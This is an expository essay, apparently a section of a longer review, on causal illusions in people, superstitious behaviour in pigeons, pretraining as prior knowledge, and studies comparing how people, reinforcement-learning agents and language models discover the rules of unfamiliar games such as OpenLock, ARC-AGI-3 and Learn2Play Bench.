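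Side effects can influence people in the same way as advice. In one experiment that Matute and colleagues review, some participants learned that a useless drug always caused side effects. They gave it less often than participants whose drug had no side effects, and had a weaker illusion that it worked. This may partly explain why ineffective remedies without side effects are popular, since people take them often and seldom find out what would have happened without them.

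People can develop the illusion just by watching. In another experiment, each observer saw exactly the same treatments and recoveries as an active participant, and the two groups had similar illusions. In the blicket puzzle, by contrast, people who chose their own tests did better than people who watched the same tests. This may be because the blicket players were trying to identify causes, while the participants with the drug were trying to cure patients.

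Telling people about another possible cause of the outcome also helps reduce causal illusions. But competition between possible causes can lead people to underrate a real one. In one experiment, participants first developed either a strong or a weaker illusion that drug A worked, although it was useless. They then saw patients take A together with drug B, which did work. Those with the stronger illusion about A rated B as less effective.

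When the outcome is unwelcome, testing less often can make matters worse. Someone who believes that row 13 brings bad luck avoids it, but would need to sit there more often to discover that nothing bad happens.

Teaching can help too. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, researchers persuaded teenagers that a piece of ordinary ferrite improved their physical and mental abilities, then revealed the trick and explained how a controlled test would have exposed it. In the drug task afterwards, these teenagers gave the drug less often and had a weaker causal illusion than a group without the lesson. The comparison does not show whether the trick or the explanation made the difference. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* suggests that people need such lessons because they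 rely on associations in their memory and do not ask whether there is a better way to identify causes.

### Whether such errors are reasonable

Some of these judgements may be reasonable. Lovibond and colleagues, as cited by Barreiro and colleagues, argue that Δp is a fair measure only if treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike. In most experiments, the instructions do not specify this. If participants assume that the sicker patients got the drug, and that only half of them would have recovered without it, they could reasonably conclude from a 75 per cent recovery rate that the drug had helped.

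Barreiro and colleagues tested this explanation in two experiments with 260 people each. Half the participants learned that a coin toss decided who got the drug, and they saw the coin land before each patient. In the second experiment, they also read why researchers assign treatments at random, and they could continue only if they correctly answered a question about it.

| | Average rating without the coin | Average rating with the coin |
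|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| Second experiment | 48.0 | 50.5 |

The coin did not reduce the illusion in either experiment. When asked why treated patients had recovered, participants most often credited both the drug and whatever had cured the untreated patients. Those who credited only the other cause rated the drug much lower. This agrees with Lovibond and colleagues' finding that people who explain the recoveries differently also rate the drug differently. But the same people gave both the ratings and the explanations, so their belief in the drug may have shaped their explanations rather than resulted from them. The results suggest that vague instructions are not the main source of the illusion.

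A different defence is that there is little evidence to go on. Suppose someone expects a drug to cure half the patients who would otherwise stay ill. If 75 per cent recover naturally, the drug should raise recovery to 87.5 per cent, a gain of 12.5 points. With 24 treated and 24 untreated patients, chance typically shifts the difference by about 11 points, so finding no difference is only weak evidence against the drug. If only 25 per cent recover naturally, the same drug should raise recovery to 62.5 per cent. That gain of 37.5 points is nearly three times the typical effect of chance, so finding no difference should change the person's mind. A careful reasoner who started with this expectation would therefore also be slower to give up on the drug when recovery was common.

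A reasonable expectation that drugs work may explain part of the illusion, but not all of it. Neglect of untreated patients may explain another part. Forty treated patients and ten untreated ones leave about as much doubt about whether the drug works as ten treated and forty untreated, but people have stronger illusions when most patients take the drug. Barreiro and colleagues' participants also rated information about treated patients as slightly more important than information about untreated ones, although a fair comparison needs both.

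Even an unreasonable error can be useful. *Reducing the causal illusion* cites research linking the illusion to lower anxiety and protection from learned helplessness, a state in which people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference. But the paper gives more weight to the harms, which include mistaken beliefs, prejudice and the use of ineffective medicines.

### Superstition and food on a timer

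In the best-known demonstration of superstition in animals, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into a corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. In a later test, a bird that hopped from side to side did so more than 10,000 times after the food stopped before it largely gave up.

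Skinner called this "a sort of superstition". He thought the food made each bird repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, so the next delivery was more likely to coincide with that action again. Some reward-trained programs could go wrong in the same way. If a REINFORCE agent receives a reward of 1 whatever it does, and the algorithm subtracts no baseline from that reward, every action the agent takes becomes more probable, so it can drift towards an arbitrary habit. Subtracting a baseline of 1 would prevent this drift.

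Later experiments cast doubt on Skinner's explanation. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded what pigeons did in each second between meals. Four birds received food every 12 seconds whatever they did, and all four ended up pecking at the wall around the food hopper just before the food came. Individual birds also flapped their wings or turned in circles, but mostly soon after eating. They were rarely doing these things when the next meal arrived, so accidental reward could not easily explain them. The pattern was much the same when the birds had to peck a key to get food.

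Evolution is a better explanation, since pigeons peck when they expect food. Staddon and Simmelhag also describe an experiment by Williams and Williams in which a light came on shortly before food, and pecking the light cancelled the food. The birds kept pecking it, although training by reward alone should have eliminated the pecking.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review similar evidence from other species. Ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons when food came on a timer, whereas chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging. Pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food often stopped almost entirely once the food no longer depended on pecking. If accidental reward were enough to maintain a habit, they should have kept pecking.

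Superstition from accidental reward also seems uncommon in people. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Ono in which 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived on a timer. Only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour. In another study, people tried to keep the word "bad" off a computer screen, though nothing they did affected it. They were more confident that they had found a way to control it when the word appeared rarely or never. But that study measured what people said, and people may invent a rule to explain a coincidence without having formed a habit.

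Ono's result is compatible with the drug experiments, which measured beliefs rather than repeated actions. Participants in those experiments had to judge one suggested cause, whereas Ono's students could do many things with three levers. Many people may accept a false cause suggested to them, even though few develop a ritual from accidental rewards.

### Evolution and childhood as pretraining

These experiments support the idea that people start with prior knowledge. One explanation is that evolution and childhood prepare people much as pretraining prepares a language model. An agent trained from scratch needs millions of actions to learn what an adult already knows about objects, gravity and doors. On this view, much of the apparent difference in causal reasoning between people and agents is a difference in earlier experience.

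The pigeons are the clearest evidence of evolution's role. Staddon and Simmelhag distinguish between the processes that produce behaviour suited to a situation before any reward arrives and the process by which reward then eliminates some of that behaviour. Language-model agents develop similarly. Pretraining largely determines what a model tries, and reward then makes some of those actions more frequent. Evolution and pretraining can both mislead. Pigeons pecked a light even when pecking lost them food, and language models learned to search the web unnecessarily when a tag already suggested searching.

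According to Dubey and colleagues, losing the knowledge that infants acquire earliest hurt players most. They cite evidence that infants have a basic notion of objects at about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. Children can't quickly recognise individual objects, or tell a step from a cliff, until around 18 months or later.

The table of results supports this only weakly. The versions that masked objects and similarity also masked meanings or surfaces, so their players had lost two kinds of knowledge. Masking meanings alone added 2.5 minutes, and masking objects as well added another 3.4. Masking surfaces alone added 2.9 minutes, and masking similarity as well added another 2.9. Proportionally, the order is reversed, since masking meanings or surfaces more than doubled the time, while the additional masking raised it by a further 60 to 80 per cent.

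The comparison with pretraining also has limits. Children drop things, pull levers and see what happens, so they learn from interventions as well as observations. A language model's pretraining text describes many experiments, but the model does not carry them out. Evolution may also have shaped how people learn, as well as what they know. If children investigate a confusing toy because they inherited a tendency to test things, giving a machine more facts might not make it do the same.

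The masked games strongly support the modest claim that prior knowledge explains much of people's speed. A more ambitious claim is that a reward-trained agent with the same prior knowledge would deal with false cues as people do. To test this, researchers must specify the relevant knowledge in advance. Otherwise they could attribute every success to the agent's prior knowledge and every failure to a mismatch between that knowledge and the task.

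Several results would support the ambitious claim. Agents prepared with relevant experience should avoid or test false cues that agents trained from scratch follow. When experimenters make that experience useless, both prepared agents and people should lose some of their advantage. The two should also make similar mistakes when their knowledge misleads them. The altered Atari games cannot settle the matter, because the people had far more prior knowledge than the agents.

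Evidence that people test a false cue more often than agents with the same relevant knowledge would count against the claim. The language models that learned to make needless web searches are suggestive evidence of this, since they surely had enough knowledge to do arithmetic without searching. But nobody gave people the same questions, tags and rewards, and people might have picked up the same habit.

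For a fairer comparison, experimenters could replace the lamp and the button in the lamp room with unfamiliar shapes and let both people and agents move them. One group of agents would start from scratch, while another would first practise in many rooms where different objects worked the hatch. If the practised agents moved the shapes as often as people did, that would support the claim. If people moved them much more often, despite not knowing what the shapes did and losing reward by moving them, something beyond knowledge of particular objects would have to explain the difference.

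## People and machines learning unfamiliar games

Several studies come close to that comparison by giving people and machines the same games with unknown rules. The earliest of them tested agents trained from scratch, which did far worse than people. In 2026, researchers added pretrained language models, which learn the games much more like people do.

### Levers in an escape room

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018), in *Human Causal Transfer*, built a virtual escape room called OpenLock. Seven levers surround a robot arm beside a locked door. Three or four of the levers are active, and the others never move. Each attempt allows two lever movements and one push on the door, after which the room resets. Players have 30 attempts to find every combination that opens the door. The levers follow one of two rules, shown here for three active levers:

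```
Common cause:    push A       -->  B and C come free  -->  push B or C  -->  door unlocks

Common effect:   push B or C  -->  A comes free       -->  push A       -->  door unlocks
```

In a new room, the active levers are in different places but the rule is the same. A player who has understood the rule only has to find out which role each lever has.

The researchers recruited 240 students. Four groups of 40 solved six rooms with three active levers, then one room with four. The last room followed either the rule they had practised or the other rule. Whichever rule it followed, people needed fewer attempts if they had practised that rule. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), which summarises later work with the task, reports that practice under either rule helped, which suggests that the difference didn't arise because practising the wrong rule did harm.

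The machine in the 2018 study was a neural network trained from scratch with double DQN, a refinement of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate rewards. It practised on up to 180,000 attempts, a thousand times as many as any person, and received extra rewards for a correct first move. These are the shares of its attempts that opened the door in the four-lever rooms:

| Rule in the practice rooms | Common-cause room | Common-effect room |
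|---|---|---|
| Common cause | about 30% | 16% |
| Common effect | about 30% | 42% |

An agent choosing at random among the 15 possible actions would open the door about once in 1,100 attempts, so this agent had learned a good deal. Practising the same rule beforehand helped it in the common-effect room but not in the common-cause room. When it trained only on four-lever rooms, it made more useless attempts as training went on, whereas people improved from room to room. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the agent had not formed the abstract rule.

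The agent had one disadvantage in the comparison, since players had to find all the combinations and it had no memory of those it had already found. Adding the number of combinations found to its input made no difference, but the researchers did not test a network with a proper memory. According to *Dark, Beyond Deep*, practice made several newer deep reinforcement-learning methods perform worse in the new rooms. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019) describes a different kind of agent, which learns separately about particular levers and the abstract rule, then uses both to plan. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), a study of how AI and people differ in causal transfer, tests current AI models on the task.

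### Grid games in a brain scanner

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared people with agents trained from scratch and with pretrained models. They used recordings of 32 people who had each played six simple grid games while a scanner measured their brain activity. Every object was a coloured square with an abstract symbol, so, as in the masked platform game, its appearance gave no clue to what it did. Players had to work out which object they controlled, what the others did and how to win. In one game, the player chases birds, which become carcasses when the player touches them. If another fleeing bird touches a carcass, the carcass turns into a predator that hunts the player. Each game had nine levels, and later levels added new rules.

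The machines were of three kinds:

- Two deep agents learned each game from scratch. One used double DQN, and the other, EfficientZero, learned a model of the game and planned with it.
- EMPA, a Bayesian program, kept track of which rules best explained what it had seen, and planned by simulating the game under those rules.
- Eight reasoning models came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. These are language models that write out their reasoning before answering, a habit that developers usually instil by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They received each state of the game as text. Their parameters stayed fixed, and they learned only by keeping earlier observations, actions and reasoning in view.

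The main measure was discovery time, the number of steps a player takes before winning a level for the first time. To compare a machine's discovery times with people's, the researchers used the earth mover's distance on a logarithmic scale:

distance = average over q of | log A(q) − log H(q) |

Here H(q) is the number of steps within which people had achieved a fraction q of their first wins, and A(q) is the same for the machine. Suppose people needed 50, 100 and 200 steps on three levels and a machine needed 500, 1,000 and 2,000. With natural logarithms, every gap is log 10, so the distance is 2.3. A machine ten times as fast as people would be just as far away. The last column below converts each distance into a typical ratio, again assuming natural logarithms:

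| Machine | Distance from people | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 25 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 | 1.3 |

EfficientZero's distance includes its practice on three simplified levels the researchers added to each game. The measure also counts only levels that a player won, so a machine can be close to people on it without being good at the games. The smallest Qwen model was within 0.65 of people, although it solved only 11 per cent of the levels.

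People solved 75 per cent of the levels. DeepSeek V3.2, the best of the reasoning models, solved 65 per cent. EMPA solved 64 per cent and double DQN 28 per cent. In an appendix table that counts levels differently and shows higher rates for most of the machines, EfficientZero solved 80 per cent. For that agent at least, the main weakness may have been how much practice it needed.

### Hints, time limits and written reasoning

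The players received different kinds of help. In the main condition, the models' prompt described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. EMPA had much more help. It started with a simulator and the whole language in which the games' rules were written, so in effect it already had the overhypotheses and had to find only the particular rules. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings per game for the deep agents. They also corrected seven programming errors in an earlier version of the double DQN agent, one of which had limited its random exploration to two of its six actions.

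People had 60 seconds per level and then moved on whether or not they had won. The models had no time limit, but had to win each level twice in a row before moving on. For some comparisons the researchers trimmed the human data to match. But the 75 per cent figure is almost exactly the share in the untrimmed recordings, so it probably includes late levels that people reached without winning the earlier ones. A model that got stuck on the third level scored nothing for the other six. The ten-point gap between people and the best model may therefore be overstated.

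The models' written reasoning shows that they experimented. In one run without hints, DeepSeek V3.2 had to work out which object it controlled. When it moved up, the dark blue square moved up, so it concluded that the square was its piece. Later it touched a gold object and lost. It wrote that gold might suggest treasure, but concluded that this object was dangerous.

When the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and left only observations and actions in view, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 65 to 18 per cent, below that of double DQN. None of the eight models succeeded more than 31 per cent of the time without reasoning.

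After first winning a level, people needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including steps that had contributed nothing. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then the key, then the door again would repeat all three stages, even after writing that it could go straight to the key. This resembles shortcut learning, since the first visit to the door had accompanied success without causing it. The habit was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent from the DeepSeek models.

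The brain-scan results are less relevant to causal learning. The reasoning models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity about ten times as well as the deep agents' did, most clearly in visual areas. But in this test, the models only read descriptions of what people had seen, and their memory was cleared at every step. Botos and colleagues interpret the result as a similarity in how models and people represent the state of a game, not in how they learn or plan.

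### Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives players neither the rules nor the goal. They see a coloured grid, press keys or click, and watch what happens. Later levels introduce new rules or combine old ones. According to *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a completed level earns full credit if the model uses as many actions as people playing for the first time, up to 115 per cent if it uses fewer, and partial credit if it uses more. An unfinished level earns nothing.

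According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games at launch, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. Scores rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | OpenAI's adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

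The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The perfect score in November comes from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and that month's two scores on the standard set-up come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that anyone can run offline.

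A set-up, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it selects. OpenAI's version also preserves more of the model's reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. This harness gave the model a better memory, but the model still had to work out the rules, so Constantin's title is only partly right to credit the harness with the higher score.

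Han and colleagues measured how much such support matters by adding it step by step. With GPT-5.6 Sol and the 25 public games, they obtained these scores:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official set-up, with the grid as rows of numbers | 13.3 |
| Pictures instead of numbers | 47.3 |
| More actions and time | 51.7 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.8 |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1 |
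| Access to every earlier picture | 94.1 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0 |

The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a low score on the official set-up was poor evidence that the model could not discover rules. It may have been unable to see or remember what had happened. Opus 5.0 finished all 25 games with the full set-up in 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for first-time players.

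In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize posts reporting that GPT-6 Astra beat human performance on 96 per cent of levels and kept a compact symbolic description of each game. For one game, the description included the direction of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and the effect of each control. Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, calls the system impressive but asks how robust the ability is outside such games.

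Results from older models can mislead for the same reasons. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on 100 games adapted from popular app-store games. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median person's score. Han and colleagues later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ten of these games, using their own set-up, and it scored above the human median.

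### Thinking aloud

Scores do not show how players learn. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 successful runs from 64 people and compared them with published records of language models playing the same games.

The researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as "clicking a green support removes it". They added code that detected when each mechanism first operated. GPT-5.6 Sol then searched the transcripts for the first sign that the player had understood it, and classified the purpose of each stretch of play. A manual check found 97 of 100 labels for understanding correct. The middle four rows below divide up the actions that served to gather information:

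| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms recognised before they first operated | 4.0% | 5.6–13.2% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A mixture of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Runs with a rough, qualitative description of a mechanism | 50.0% | 14.3% |

Both groups often tested hypotheses. One person guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, drew it and checked where the character went. When the character later landed in an unexpected place, the person tried other patterns and proposed that the pattern's size mattered.

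People tried things just to see what would happen more often than the models did. One person said they did not know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them and tried to jump over them. The size of this difference is uncertain because many of the models' actions fell into the mixed category. If all of those actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the models' total would be 46 per cent, slightly more than people's.

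Models recognised a mechanism before it first operated more often than people did. Prior knowledge is one likely reason, since a player may guess from the picture alone that a green square is the goal. Liu and colleagues caution that players may also have inferred a mechanism from related events or earlier levels. People may also have understood some mechanisms before mentioning them, whereas models write down much more. This difference in reporting also affects the count of mistakes. The researchers found 15 firm but false beliefs about mechanisms in the 144 human runs, compared with 593 in 119 successful model runs. People later corrected 11 of their 15 and models 451 of their 593, which are similar proportions.

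The study includes only successful human runs. People had to finish a practice game within ten minutes to take part, and their session ended if they gave up on a game. Those who failed may have wandered aimlessly or clung to a false rule, but the data don't show how often that happened. Most of the model runs in the comparison were successful too. The results therefore describe how successful players learned and can't be used to compare the success rates of people and models.

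*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) reports weaker results for models as experimenters. In this game, a player sees arrangements of coloured blocks and has to find the logical rule that some of them obey, such as "an odd number of pieces". The player builds new arrangements as tests, and can propose a rule only after correctly predicting a test's result. People won 73.3 per cent of their games. An agent that was built on GPT-5 mini and chose its own tests won 44.5 per cent, and many of its tests gave it almost no information. The gap is hard to interpret, because people played only some of the agent's 22 games and GPT-5 mini is a small, older model. Still, the strong scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not extend to every language model or every kind of experiment.

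### Rules that contradict experience

Prior knowledge is less helpful when a game contradicts it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with new or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players attempt each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier attempts, though the agents' parameters stay fixed.

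Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. These are average best scores, with 100 as the reference score for each game:

| Player | Best score |
|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 |
| Average person | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 |

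Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses that also let a model write and run programs. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat every agent. But the top row shows the best of more than 20 people in each game, chosen after they had played, while each agent's score is an average over three runs. The average person did worse than every agent except GPT-5 Mini.

The researchers also compared how players responded to setbacks, using the ten games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for agents. People also repeated less of their previous sequence of actions. On a scale where 1 means an identical sequence, consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. Li and colleagues suggest that people change strategy more readily.

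The evidence that people and agents recover at different rates is weak. People recovered from 13 of 39 setbacks and agents from 52 of 238, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The people were the three best players of each game. The agents were six versions of Claude Opus 5 with different kinds of memory, including one that forgot everything between attempts. A fairer test would compare average players with the strongest agents.

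Individual runs show more clearly how an agent can get stuck. In a game about combining gems, Claude Opus 5 failed with one combination and drew a general causal rule from that single failure, writing "never combine tier-3 gems". It stopped testing the rule and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. People stop testing too. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, the two best players made 74 and 57 tests in their first three attempts, but only one test in total in their last two.

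The other ten games changed their characters, objects or layouts between attempts but kept the same rules, much as OpenLock moved its levers. In a game about pleasing a boss, Claude Opus 5 learned which items on a boss's desk indicated which preferences and used this with new bosses, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from the beginning. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 3.5 across these ten games. Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. The weakest agents sometimes carried over the wrong lesson. In a game about choosing dishes for a king with unknown tastes, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the menu changed and the king sometimes refused the dish.

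### Reward training with and without prior experience

Language models complicate the contrast between reinforcement-learning agents and people because they are also trained partly by reinforcement learning. In the scanner study, reasoning models trained partly by reward discovered rules at close to human speed, while agents trained from scratch needed many times more experience. Slow learning that does not carry over to new situations is therefore more typical of agents trained from scratch on a single task, and training by reward does not inevitably produce it.

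Pretraining is the obvious explanation, but it is not the only difference between the two kinds of machine. The reasoning models could also look back at everything that had happened and reason about it in writing. They did poorly when they could not write, so pretraining alone was not enough in that set-up. The reinforcement learning that improves written reasoning may also have made the models more like people. Researchers could separate the two influences by testing a pretrained model on the same games before and after its reinforcement learning. EMPA learned nearly as fast as people without any pretraining, but only because its designers had supplied the possible kinds of rule. A learner may therefore mainly need a good set of hypotheses, regardless of their source.

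These games also reward players for finding causes. None of the studies included a false cue, so they don't show whether models would look for the cause if following a false cue also earned the reward. The experiment with tags and web searches showed that pretrained agents can learn such cues.

The models in that experiment also learned differently, because rewards changed their parameters. In the game studies, the models' parameters stayed fixed during play, and the models used feedback only by reading it and reasoning about it. A model can therefore test hypotheses much as a person does in a new game, and still learn a shortcut when its developers train it further with rewards.
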